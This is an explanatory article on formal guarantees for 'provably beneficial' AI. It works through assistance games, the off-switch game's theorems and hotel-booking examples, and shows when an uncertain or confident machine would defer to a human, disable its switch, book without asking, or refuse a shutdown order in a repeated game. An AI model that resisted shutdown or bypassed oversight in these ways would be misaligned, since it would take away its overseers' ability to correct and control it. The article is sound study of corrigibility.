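# What formal proof can and cannot guarantee about beneficial AI behavior

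## What "provably beneficial" means

Provably beneficial AI is artificial intelligence with a mathematical guarantee that, under stated conditions, it will benefit humans. The term comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016. The center's purpose, Russell writes in *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), is to turn AI research as a whole towards provably beneficial systems. Fortune (2026) still used the phrase to describe the center when reporting a speech in New Delhi, where Russell remarked on how far companies and governments are from that goal.

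Engineers ordinarily give an AI system a fixed objective and let it optimize, an approach Russell calls the standard model. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that people can almost never write down their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a wrong objective will try to stop anyone from interfering with it. He proposes instead a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out unsure what those preferences are and treats human behavior as its evidence about them. He and his colleagues have proved several theorems about such machines. The best known concerns a small game in which a machine unsure of a human's preferences has reason to let the human switch it off. How much this theorem guarantees outside the game is a harder question.

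### A theorem is a conditional

Every theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, this conclusion follows", and its proof doesn't show that the assumptions hold. A theorem is therefore "only as good as the assumptions that go into it", as Russell (2019) writes in *Human Compatible*. He compares 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 with Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians 357 years to prove. The truth of both is already contained in the axioms, the assertions from which a proof begins, and the hundred-odd pages of the proof of Fermat's theorem only make it explicit.

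An example adapted from the book shows how this works when the subject is a person. A program books flights for Harriet and does not know whether she prefers the aisle or the window. Her *utility* is a number measuring how desirable an outcome is to her, say 10 for the seat she prefers and 4 for the other. The program's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns to her possible preferences before it observes anything, say 60 percent for the window and 40 percent for the aisle. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Booking a window seat has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and booking an aisle seat has 6.4, so the program books the window.

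Now suppose the program watches Harriet before it books. An airline assigns her a window seat, and she accepts it without opening the seat map. Suppose also that people who like windows do this 80 percent of the time and people who like aisles 20 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that she prefers the window from 60 to about 86 percent, and the expected utility of a window seat on her next flight to 9.1. Had she opened the map, the probability would have dropped to 27 percent and the program would have booked the aisle. Averaged over both cases, watching her raises the program's score from 7.6 to 8.8, and it is a small theorem that, given these numbers, no other rule that uses the same observation does better.

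But perhaps Harriet was in a hurry and would have taken any seat, though Russell's version of the story includes the guess that she probably wasn't. Her acceptance is then no evidence of which seat she prefers. The chance that she prefers the window is still 60 percent, and the booking is worth 7.6 on average, not the 9.1 that the program computes. The program's calculation is correct at every step, but it rests on the false assumption that her acceptance depended on her preference.

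In an *assistance game*, the general form of this situation, a machine tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing what that utility is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the formal definition, and the older name, CIRL, comes from its title. The definition specifies a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a discount factor for later rewards, and a reward function with a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The value of θ is drawn at random at the start from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees it. Both players then act at each step and receive the same reward.

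This set-up adds two features to the seat example. Harriet is now a player who can act in order to teach, for instance by opening the seat map just to show the program that she cares. The robot's payoff is also defined as the human's own reward, so their interests cannot conflict, and anything that goes wrong in the game comes from ignorance or poor coordination. The game assumes this shared interest, which the builders of a real machine would have to create.

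### What Russell hopes to prove

In pure mathematics, axioms are true by definition. A proof about AI systems needs axioms that are true of the real world, and if they aren't, Russell writes, "you've proved something about an imaginary world". He thinks such proofs can still be useful, just as engineers get useful results by assuming perfectly rigid beams that no one could manufacture. But he describes the phrase "provably beneficial" as "an aspiration rather than a promise".

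The book sketches the kind of theorem he would eventually like to see. Suppose a machine has certain components, connected to each other and to their surroundings in a certain way, with learning algorithms that optimize certain internal rewards, and suppose a few further conditions hold. Then, with very high probability, the machine's behavior will come very close in value, for humans, to the best behavior that any machine with the same computational and physical capabilities could achieve. In symbols (which are not Russell's), let V(M) be the value to humans of what machine M does, and V* the highest value within reach of any machine of equal capability. The hoped-for conclusion is

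Pr[ V(M) ≥ V* − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

with ε and δ both small. Russell compares the machine with its equals because perfect behavior is almost certainly out of computational reach, even in the game of Go. He allows for δ because luck can mislead anything that learns: a roulette ball might land on zero forty times in a row at an honest table. And he wants the guarantee to hold however intelligent the components become, since a guarantee that lapsed as the machine improved would be useless against the problem he is worried about. He does not fix the size of ε. Where the stakes include the future of humanity, "very close in value" could still cover a large loss.

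The 2017 slides give a more modest "desired theorem": "The human is provably better off with the robot." This compares having the robot with having no robot, so a machine could meet the standard while falling far short of what its hardware allows. Existing results are of this modest kind. In the 2022 essay, Russell reports that under certain assumptions, a robot that solves an assistance game has nonnegative value to humans. Nonnegative includes zero, so a robot that does nothing would qualify. The assumptions concern the prior's bias and its support, meaning the range of preferences to which it gives any probability.

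Russell says in the book that researchers are a long way from proving anything like the ambitious theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world. His chapter mostly assumes a rational human. He compares this to assuming that a beam is rigid, but concedes that the rationality assumption is probably much worse because people are not even close to rational. Some of the insights still hold with a certain amount of randomness in human behavior, but he says it is far from clear what happens with the full complexity of real people.

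Russell also warns that a successful proof of safety can mislead if its assumptions are unrealistically strong or its definition of safety is too weak. When a proof fails, he would rather have engineers redesign the machine so that it has no incentive to alter critical parts of its code than give in to the temptation to add another assumption, such as that the code never changes. He accepts a few assumptions because without them there would be nothing to do, including that the universe follows discernible laws and that humans have roughly coherent and more or less stable preferences. The second looks much less secure, because Russell himself treats the changeability of human preferences as a serious philosophical challenge to the whole idea.

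Five years later, Russell made a stronger claim in *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024). Given that machines will exceed human abilities and that humans should keep control, he called provably beneficial systems the only option other than having no computers at all. He explained that this means "formal mathematical guarantees" with a lot of apparatus around them. He also said that builders who do the job right would not need to test the result, whereas in the book an engineer tests the finished system after checking the assumptions. He remained careful about what can be proved. He thinks it provable "under certain assumptions" that humans will be happy with the outcome if machines solve assistance games, but he added that real human irrationality, and a world of many humans and many machines, still need a lot of work. He called the idea that many such machines would not get in each other's way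 a "folk theorem" that nobody has properly formulated, let alone proved.

### Optimal play, algorithms and deployed systems

The word "provably" can attach to three different things, and much of the confusion about it comes from sliding between them.

One meaning of "provably beneficial" is optimal play in a game, as in Russell's paperclip game. Harriet values a paperclip at p dollars and a staple at 1 − p dollars. The robot does not know p and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the robot answers two staples with 90 staples, and one of each with 50 of each. Harriet then earns a total of 92(1 − p) dollars if she makes two staples and 51 dollars if she makes one of each, so she should make two staples whenever p is below 1 − 51/92, or about 44.6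 cents. By symmetry, she should make two paperclips when p is above about 55.4 cents, and one of each in between.

The robot never learns p, yet according to Russell it acts just as it would if it did. This is almost true. When p is between 44.4 and 44.6 cents, a robot that knew p would make 50 of each, but the difference costs Harriet at most about eleven cents. Russell calls the robot provably beneficial to Harriet under the stated assumptions, provided that she plays the game correctly. That condition matters because the reverse code, in which two paperclips mean "I want staples", is also stable: neither player gains by abandoning it alone. If Harriet uses one code and the robot reads the other, she gets 90 of the wrong item.

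Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that one can find the best pair of policies by solving a planning problem for a single agent, and that the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its current probabilities over θ. But they noted that finding the best pair is not the same as solving the game in a real implementation, because the best pair assumes perfect coordination before the human learns θ.

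A guarantee can also bound how long an algorithm takes and how well it does. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In each of T rounds, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They compare the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. They prove that any shortfall from a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of that benchmark grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the human and assistant agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of her actions to assistant policies,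 the bound improves to the square root of T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, which few complexity theorists believe.

This is a real advance on knowing only that good play exists, but it relies on a simplified setting. The human and the assistant both run the prescribed algorithms, and the human's algorithm requires her to recompute a joint policy for the two of them from her whole history of preferences, which no actual user will do. The assistant sees the true reward after every round, whereas a real assistant would see clicks or ratings. The setting also fixes the sequence of preferences before play starts, so the assistant cannot change what the human wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

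Most people probably take "provably beneficial AI" as a claim about a deployed system rather than a game or an algorithm. That system includes the trained model, software and hardware, in use among people who have not read any theorem. Russell's target theorem points to the same kind of claim, since it refers to components and connections. Proving it would require showing that the system implements the algorithm and that its surroundings match the model in the proof, including the physical side channels that attackers use to defeat provably secure software. The paperclip game and the learning bounds are not meant to show this.

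### Deferring, avoiding a harm, doing good

The theorems also differ in their conclusions, and a shift from one conclusion to another is easier to miss. Russell's lecture slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list two theorems one below the other: the robot has a positive incentive to let humans switch it off, and the robot is provably beneficial. *Is ‘provably beneficial’ AI possible?*, AI for Good's report on his 2020 keynote, goes further and applies "provably beneficial" to the design itself, an assistant that defers to the human and asks permission before it acts.

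Harriet's booking program shows that deferring to her, benefiting her and avoiding a particular harm are different properties. If the program asks her about every seat and books whatever she clicks, it defers completely, but it books her a bad seat when she clicks carelessly. If it has worked out her taste and books the right seat without asking, it benefits her but never defers. A program that books nothing is certain never to charge her card twice, but it is useless.

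How hard a proof is also depends on its conclusion. Proving that a system does good requires some account of what is good for people. Proving that it avoids a harm requires only a definition of that harm, which is why Russell, who said in the 2024 talk that "safe" is too general to define, wants developers to prove that their systems will not cross specific red lines, such as replicating without permission. Proving that it defers to a human requires the least, because the human supplies the judgment. Recent theoretical results are often about deference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, shows that when the human is only boundedly rational, a robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility. This is a necessary condition, so a robot could meet it and still escape supervision,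 and a supervised robot need not be doing anyone any good. The conclusion of the off-switch theorem, which concerns optimal play in a game, is also that the machine defers.

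## The off-switch theorem, step by step

Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective would resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct. His example is a robot whose job is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell, asks whether the machine in an assistance game would leave its off switch alone. Its main answer is Theorem 1, which takes only a few lines of algebra to prove.

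### The game

The off-switch game has two players, a human named Harriet and a machine, and lasts one round. The machine moves first and must decide whether to take a particular action, such as booking a hotel room for Harriet. It can act without consulting her, which includes disabling the switch or bypassing her in any other way. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer to her by proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

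Write U for the utility of the action to Harriet. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Machine's move | If Harriet would switch it off | If Harriet would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

Harriet's reply matters only in the last row. We can set the value of "off" at zero because only differences in value between outcomes affect the choice. A positive U therefore means the action is better for her than having the machine off, and a negative U means it is worse.

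Harriet knows U, but the machine has only a prior over it. The game assumes that she cannot describe U directly to the machine, as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) restate in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. Her yes or no is the only message that passes between them. Wängberg and colleagues also stress that the game covers any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human, so it doesn't require a literal switch. In the hotel case, "off" means that the booking doesn't happen.

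The last part of the model is how Harriet replies. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when its utility is U. A *rational* human, in the sense the paper uses for Theorem 1, always lets the action go ahead when U is zero or more and always stops it when U is negative, so π(U) is either 1 or 0. This is stricter than the everyday meaning of "rational", which still applies to a sensible person who approves a hotel that turns out to have a nightclub underneath.

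### Deriving Theorem 1

The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the machine's best option without asking. In symbols, with E for the average over the machine's prior,

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

The first term is the value of deferring. Harriet lets the action happen with probability π(U), which pays U, and otherwise the payoff is zero. The second term is the better of the two moves that leave her out, since acting is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth nothing. (The paper's prose describes Δ as the gap between acting and the next best option, but its formula is the one above.)

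By the first half of Theorem 1, Δ is never negative when the human is rational. If U is positive, Harriet lets the machine go ahead, so deferring yields U, the same as acting and more than switching off. If U is negative, she stops the machine, so deferring yields zero, the same as switching off and more than acting. Deferring therefore does at least as well as either alternative whatever U is, and so also on average.

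To find the size of Δ, split the prior at zero. Let G be the probability that U is positive times the average of U in those cases, and let L be the probability that U is negative times the average size of the harm in those cases. Acting without asking brings both the good cases and the bad ones, so it is worth G − L. Deferring to a rational human brings only the good ones, so it is worth G. Then

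Δ = G − max{G − L, 0} = min{L, G}

L is the loss the machine avoids by asking Harriet instead of acting, because she stops the harmful cases. G is what it gains by asking instead of switching itself off. Δ is the advantage of asking over the better of these two alternatives, so it is the smaller of L and G.

The second half of the theorem follows. If the prior gives some probability to a positive U and some to a negative U, then G and L are both above zero, and so is Δ. Deferring is then the only optimal move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fill in the remaining technical step by showing that if the chance of a harm larger than some positive amount c is at least ε, then L is at least c × ε.

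If the prior gives one of the two signs zero probability, Δ is exactly zero. The machine then loses nothing by asking, but it may also lose nothing by going ahead without asking. A non-negative Δ therefore does not guarantee an incentive to leave the switch alone, because at Δ = 0 the machine expects to do equally well by disabling it.

To produce deference, the assistant's uncertainty must also include doubt about whether the action is better or worse than being off. Suppose the assistant knows only that the hotel is worth somewhere between 10 and 110 to Harriet. It is very unsure how much she will like the room, but there is no chance of harm, so L and Δ are both zero. On his Future of Life Institute slides, Russell claims that a robot with uncertainty about its objective won't disable its off switch, but in the game this is guaranteed only when the robot is unsure whether the action is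 better than being off.

### Two hotels

Russell's book *Human Compatible* illustrates the theorem with a hotel booking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells the example and adds a second version with a more confident assistant.

In Russell's version, the assistant is considering an expensive hotel, and it treats every utility from −40 to 60 as equally likely. The average is 10 and doing nothing is worth zero, so an assistant that could not ask would book. If it asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Harriet approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average, and a 40 percent chance that she refuses, which is worth zero. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The shortcut gives the same answer, because a 40 percent chance of harm times an average harm of 20 is 8, which is the expected loss from bad bookings that asking prevents.

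In Neth's version the utilities run from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90 percent sure that Harriet would want the hotel. Booking is now worth 40. She approves with probability 0.9, and the average utility when she does is 45, so deferring is worth 40.5. Δ has dropped to 0.5.

The assistant still asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues emphasize that their reasoning holds even for a machine that is highly confident the action is good, and the second hotel bears them out. But the incentive is sixteen times smaller than in the first, although the chance that Harriet dislikes the hotel has fallen only to a quarter of what it was. The reason is that two things shrink together. Bad bookings become rarer, and the ones that remain are milder, with an average harm of 5 in place of 20. Sliding the same range of 100 units further up continues the pattern:

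| Utilities the assistant considers possible | Chance of harm | Book without asking | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 50% | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |
| 0 to 100 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In this family of examples, the incentive Δ is 50 times the square of the estimated chance of harm, so when that estimate falls by a factor of 10, the incentive falls by a factor of 100.

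A machine can also become confident because its range of possibilities narrows while the average stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot this case for a bell-curve prior, and Δ falls toward zero as the curve narrows. If the average utility is 10, for instance, Δ is about 4.0 when the standard deviation is 20, about 0.8 when it is 10, and about 0.04 when it is 5.

Asking also helps when the expected utility is negative. Let the utilities run from −60 to 40, so that the assistant expects Harriet to dislike the hotel. Without asking, it would do nothing. Asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so Δ is 8 again, but this time the gain comes from good bookings that the assistant would have missed. With a rational human, asking is never worse than doing nothing, which is why the paper can also claim that the machine has no incentive to switch itself off.

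### Why a random human removes the incentive

The machine would have no incentive to let Harriet switch it off if her reply were unrelated to what the action is worth to her, as a lightning strike that shut it off would be.

To see this, suppose she lets the action go ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever U is. Deferring is then worth p × E[U], which lies somewhere between zero and E[U]. The machine can already have the better of those two without asking, so

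Δ = p × E[U] − max{E[U], 0} ≤ 0

In the first hotel example, a rational Harriet approves the booking 60 percent of the time. If a weighted coin with the same approval rate replaced her, the machine would meet just as many refusals, but they would fall on good and bad bookings alike. Deferring would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 instead of 18, and Δ would fall from 8 to −4, so the machine would have nothing to gain from asking. The 12-unit difference is the covariance between Harriet's approval and the booking's utility, which is the extra value that comes from her saying yes in the right cases.

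Uncertainty makes no difference here, because the formula for the random human contains only the average E[U]. An assistant that is quite sure the hotel is worth 10 behaves just like one that puts it anywhere between −40 and 60. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the normal situation in AI. If an agent can learn nothing more about its reward, it can replace its distribution over rewards with the average and behave exactly the same. The equivalence breaks in the off-switch game because Harriet's decision carries information about U. An agent that does not treat a press of the switch as evidence against its estimate is likely to have an incentive either to protect itself or to switch itself off.

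Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same point to explain why an earlier attempt fell short. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. By Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' account, the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. They consider that set-up essentially analogous to the game with a random human. In that game Δ is never positive, and it is zero only in special cases, such as when the average utility is exactly zero or the human is certain to approve an action that the machine already favors.

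### A machine that is certain

Theorem 1 covers an uncertain machine and a perfect human. Under Corollary 1, if the machine is instead certain that U has one particular value, u, then deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational.

The definition of Δ gives this directly. With no uncertainty left, E[U] is just u, and deferring is worth π(u) × u. Subtracting the better of u and zero leaves two cases:

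Δ = −u × (1 − π(u)) if u ≥ 0

Δ = u × π(u) if u < 0

Neither can be positive. The first is zero if Harriet is sure to approve a good action, and the second is zero if she is sure to stop a bad one. Unless u is exactly zero, any chance of a mistake makes Δ negative. If the assistant is certain that the hotel is worth 40 to Harriet, and she approves such bookings 99 percent of the time, deferring is worth 39.6 and Δ is −0.4, so the assistant books without asking. In Neth's example, the assistant asked even though booking was also worth 40 on average.

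The paper appears to print these two expressions with their conditions swapped. As printed, both would be non-negative for every possible human, so a machine certain of the utility would defer even to a coin flip, which is the opposite of what the corollary claims. The corollary is correct, but its condition is slightly stronger than necessary. Only Harriet's response to the value u matters, so she could judge every other hotel badly.

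A second slip is to describe Δ as positive when the machine is certain. In that case Δ is never positive, and if Harriet is perfectly rational it is zero, so the machine is indifferent to keeping its off switch. One version of the paper introduces the corollary by calling a rational human necessary for Δ > 0, and Wängberg and colleagues likewise report that, when the machine is certain, Δ is positive if and only if the human is rational. The conference version, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), correctly has Δ ≥ 0.

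So the machine in the game strictly prefers to defer only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences and her choices track her utility. The need for uncertainty is specific to the game. Wängberg and colleagues list other proposals for getting an agent to accept shutdown, including a utility function that makes it indifferent to human interference, a design that prevents it from learning that shutdown is possible, and a plain preference for being off. None of these requires uncertainty about human preferences. The off-switch game does because the machine's only goal is Harriet's utility, and without uncertainty that goal gives it no reason to wait for her.

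### Deferring as free information

G, the value of deferring to a rational human, is also the value the machine would get if someone told it whether U was positive or negative and then let it choose. It would act if U was positive and switch itself off if U was negative. Under Theorem 1, then, Δ is exactly the value of learning the sign of U.

A general theorem, which Neth credits to I. J. Good's 1967 work, covers such situations. Free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, provided the agent's reasoning and choices meet certain conditions. Intuitively, this is because the agent can always ignore the information and do what it was going to do anyway. In the flight example, the same effect raised the program's expected score from 7.6 to 8.8 when it watched Harriet choose her seat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to this theorem.

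Neth shows that the analogy is imperfect, because a machine that defers gives up the freedom to choose that an agent keeps when it merely receives information. Once Harriet has refused, the machine can't book the hotel. With a rational Harriet, the machine loses nothing by deferring, since she makes the choice it would have made with her knowledge. But with the 99 percent Harriet, a machine certain that the hotel is worth 40 gets only 39.6 by obeying her, whereas it would get the full 40 if it could hear her answer and ignore it. Free information still has a value of at least zero in that case, but Δ is negative. The theorem about information therefore guarantees deference only if the human also makes the right decision.

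### The results and their assumptions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the following about the game:

1. If the human is rational, Δ is at least zero, whatever the machine's prior.
2. If the human is rational and the prior gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, Δ is greater than zero and deferring is the only optimal move.
3. If the machine is certain of a nonzero utility, Δ is at most zero, and it is zero only when the human is sure to make the right choice about that action.

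A further theorem in the paper deals with humans who make mistakes. The three results above rest on these assumptions:

- The game lasts one round. The machine has no later tasks for which it might want to stay on, and no history of Harriet's refusals to learn from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the result for rational humans again, in a model where the human first communicates her preferences and the machine estimates her utilities from them, and it still leaves repeated interaction to future work.
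- There is one human, so nobody disputes whose yes or no counts.
- There is one machine, and it has only three moves. It cannot talk Harriet into approving, and once it has deferred it keeps to her answer. It also has nowhere else to learn about U, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. In the first hotel example, an assistant that could learn Harriet's utility for free from her old hotel reviews would earn 18 without asking her, and Δ would fall from 8 to 0.
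- The payoffs are shared, as in every assistance game.
- Asking is free. If each question cost Harriet one unit in time or annoyance, Δ would be 7 for the first hotel and −0.5 for the second, and the more confident assistant would stop asking.
- The human knows the utility of the action and always acts on it. She has to know what the action will lead to as well as what she likes. This assumption does most of the work in the proof, because it makes deferring at least as good as the alternatives for every single value of U.
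- The prior is correct, in that the machine's initial beliefs match the distribution from which U actually comes. The first result would hold without this. But with a wrong prior, Δ is only the machine's own estimate of what it gains by asking, and a prior that wrongly rules out harm makes that estimate zero.
- The machine is optimal. It computes these expected utilities without error and always takes the option with the highest one.

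## When the human errs or asking has a cost

Theorem 1 guarantees deference only to a human who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption untenable in many situations, and their second theorem allows the human to sometimes give the wrong answer. The machine can then have an incentive not to defer, even when it is uncertain.

### Uncertainty against error

The human in Theorem 2 is *noisily rational*: she usually chooses what is better for her, and she errs less often when more is at stake. The chance that she lets an action of utility U go ahead is

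π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. As β shrinks to zero she becomes rational, and as it grows her answers approach coin flips. If β is 10, Harriet approves a hotel worth −5 to her 38 percent of the time, but she approves one worth −40 only 2 percent of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the machine's prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

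Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU] − |μ| Pr(C)

The second term is the loss from letting someone else decide. Without asking, the machine's best choice is to act if μ is positive and to switch itself off if μ is negative. C is the event that Harriet overrules that choice. If she did so at random, each overruling would lose |μ| on average, so the expected loss would be |μ| times the probability of C.

The first term measures how much is gained because her answers depend on the action's utility, U, rather than being random. The slope dπ/dU is the rise in her chance of approving for each extra unit of utility, and E averages it over the prior. Multiplying this average by the variance σ² gives the covariance between her approval and U, which was 12 units in the first hotel example. The term is small if her answers barely depend on U or if the machine is already fairly sure of U.

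For a hotel with μ = 10, σ = 20 and β = 10, an extra unit of utility raises Harriet's chance of approving by 1.405 percentage points on average, so the first term is 400 × 0.01405 = 5.62. She refuses 35.2 percent of the time, so the second term is 3.52. The difference, Δ, is 2.10, so the assistant asks. If Harriet were rational, the two terms would be 7.04 and 3.09. Her mistakes make asking less valuable because her approval follows the utility less closely and she refuses more often.

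Halving σ to 10 lowers the first term to 1.78 but the second only to 3.03, so Δ is −1.25 and the assistant books without asking. It would still ask if Harriet were rational. With μ and β both at 10, the assistant stops asking when σ falls below about 14.

If μ is zero, the second term vanishes and the machine asks no matter how noisy the human is, because it has no best guess that her errors could override. If the average slope is negative, meaning that she tends to block the better actions, the machine never asks.

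Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the other extreme with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely, and if something were wrong with the car, the toddler could hardly understand the problem or respond to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving on is worth 10 on average with σ = 2, and that the toddler has β = 100. The first term is then 0.01 and the second 4.75, so Δ is −4.74. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for such a car to offer the child an off switch. But by the same calculation, the car would ignore a competent adult if it mistakenly gave her the toddler's β.

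Since σ² multiplies the first term, a designer might try to increase deference by making the machine less certain than its evidence warrants. The paper simulates this for a designer who sells machines to customers with varied tastes. The machine is most valuable to them when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian calculation. More uncertainty than that strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers its value, which falls faster when the machine has more actions to choose from.

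### Other priors and other mistakes

Wängberg and colleagues object that bell-curve beliefs and this particular pattern of error are often unnatural assumptions. Their version allows any prior. It also allows any kind of irrationality, on the ground that with only two possible answers, every kind comes down to some chance of giving the wrong one. Five statistics then fix the machine's choice:

- the probability that the action is good for the human (U at least zero);
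- its average utility when it is good;
- its average utility when it is bad;
- the probability that she answers correctly when it is good;
- the probability that she answers correctly when it is bad.

The first three determine G, the expected gain from the good cases, and L, the expected loss from the bad ones. Write a for the chance that Harriet blocks a good action and b for the chance that she approves a bad one. Then

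Value of deferring = (1 − a)G − bL

(The theorem as printed has the probability of a correct answer where b should be, but its proof correctly uses b.) Acting without asking is worth G − L, so asking beats acting when (1 − b)L is greater than aG, meaning that the harm Harriet would prevent exceeds the good she would block.

Which of the human's mistakes matters depends on what the machine would do without asking. If Harriet sometimes approved bad hotels but never refused a good one, a would be zero and asking could never be worse than booking outright. A machine inclined to act stops asking because it expects mistaken refusals, whereas mistaken approvals are the reason not to ask for a machine inclined to switch itself off.

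To make the model fully game-theoretic, Wängberg and colleagues represent an erring human as a rational player who, with some probability, has the opposite utility function and so tries to minimize her own welfare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* calls this unrealistic. That objection is fair as psychology, but it doesn't affect the formula, which depends only on the error rates. The paper also identifies a more ordinary source of apparent error. A person forced to choose between two things she cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and so look irrational to the machine.

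A more serious limitation is that the five numbers suffice only if the chance of error is unrelated to the size of the stakes, both among the good cases and among the bad ones. The noisily rational human violates this condition because she mostly makes mistakes about hotels that hardly matter to her. In the worked case with σ = 20, she approves about 82 percent of the good hotels and 26 percent of the bad ones. Putting these averages into the formula gives a Δ of about 0.4, but the true figure is 2.1. The formula underestimates Δ because it treats her mistakes as if they were about hotels with average stakes.

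### Misleading answers

How many mistakes does it take to stop a confident machine from asking? Neth works this out for his hotel with utilities from −10 to 90. Suppose Harriet's answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. Here G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so deferring is worth

40.5 − 40.5ε − 0.5ε = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking outright is worth 40. The assistant therefore books without asking once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent.

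The same calculation for the first hotel, with utilities from −40 to 60, gives a threshold of 8/26, or about 31 percent. For utilities from −1 to 99, the threshold is about one in 9,800. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, an assistant can be confident enough to stop asking.

Neth gives several reasons why an answer might mislead. The assistant may mishear "yes" as "no" over a poor connection, or Harriet may be lying, perhaps for strategic reasons. She may also be deceiving herself about what she wants. Neth doubts that designers could feasibly make the assistant ignore these possibilities. An assistant that could not imagine people misrepresenting their preferences would also do badly at many real tasks, such as playing *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

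The 1.2 percent figure depends on errors being equally common at all stakes. If Harriet is noisily rational instead, she can get about 8 percent of these decisions wrong on average before the assistant stops asking, because most of her errors concern hotels worth close to zero. Errors caused by a bad connection, or by lying about something important, would not be concentrated in such low-stakes decisions. The safe error rate therefore depends on the kind of error, and a machine would have to estimate both the kind and the frequency.

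The example also shows how a machine can be willing to learn but not to defer. Let ε be 2 percent. If Harriet refuses, there is still a 15.5 percent chance that she would like the hotel, because refusals are rare and the assistant started out 90 percent sure. When she would like it, it is worth 45 on average, and when she wouldn't, it is worth −5. So even after a refusal, the expected utility of booking is

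0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5 ≈ 2.8

An assistant free to choose after hearing the answer would book either way, so its expected utility stays at 40. An assistant that defers has to accept the refusal, which lowers its expected utility to 39.68. Neth adds that an assistant that listens to Harriet and then overrides her is no better than one that never asks.

### Repetition and the price of a question

A one-round game also leaves out reasons for a machine to stay on. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes, in turn, the off-switch game's assumptions that there is only one round, that the human is rational, and that there is no penalty for asking questions. In their version, the human cannot force the machine off, and the machine counts as corrigible if it switches itself off when she tells it to.

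In the first variant, the game runs for 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1. The machine proposes the first action, and the human tells it to switch off. In a one-round game, it would gain nothing by refusing. But with 99 rounds left and another action that might be good, the machine does better to stay on, idle, and propose that action in the next round, where approval could bring in up to 99 units. Even if it gives the second action only a 1 percent chance of being worth +1, staying on is worth about one unit, and it risks nothing because it can ask before acting and idle if refused.

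The human in this game makes no mistakes, but her refusal has to mean both "don't do that" and "stop altogether". Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving her a third answer, "wait", for when the proposal is bad but something else is worth doing. If she says "off" when she could have said "wait", the machine can conclude that none of its actions is worth doing, so it has no reason to stay on. This makes the human's task harder, because she must now judge everything the machine might usefully do later, including actions it has not yet proposed.

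In Freedman and Gleave's second test, the human approves a good plan 90 percent of the time and mistakenly orders a shutdown the other 10 percent. If she makes no mistakes on bad bookings, this error rate lowers Δ from 8 to 6.2 for the first hotel and from 0.5 to −3.55 for the second, so only the second assistant, which is more confident, stops asking. They expect the error rate to rise with the length of the plan, because a person can judge a single action more easily than a hundred-step plan with branches. They suggest that the machine ask only about small, simple steps.

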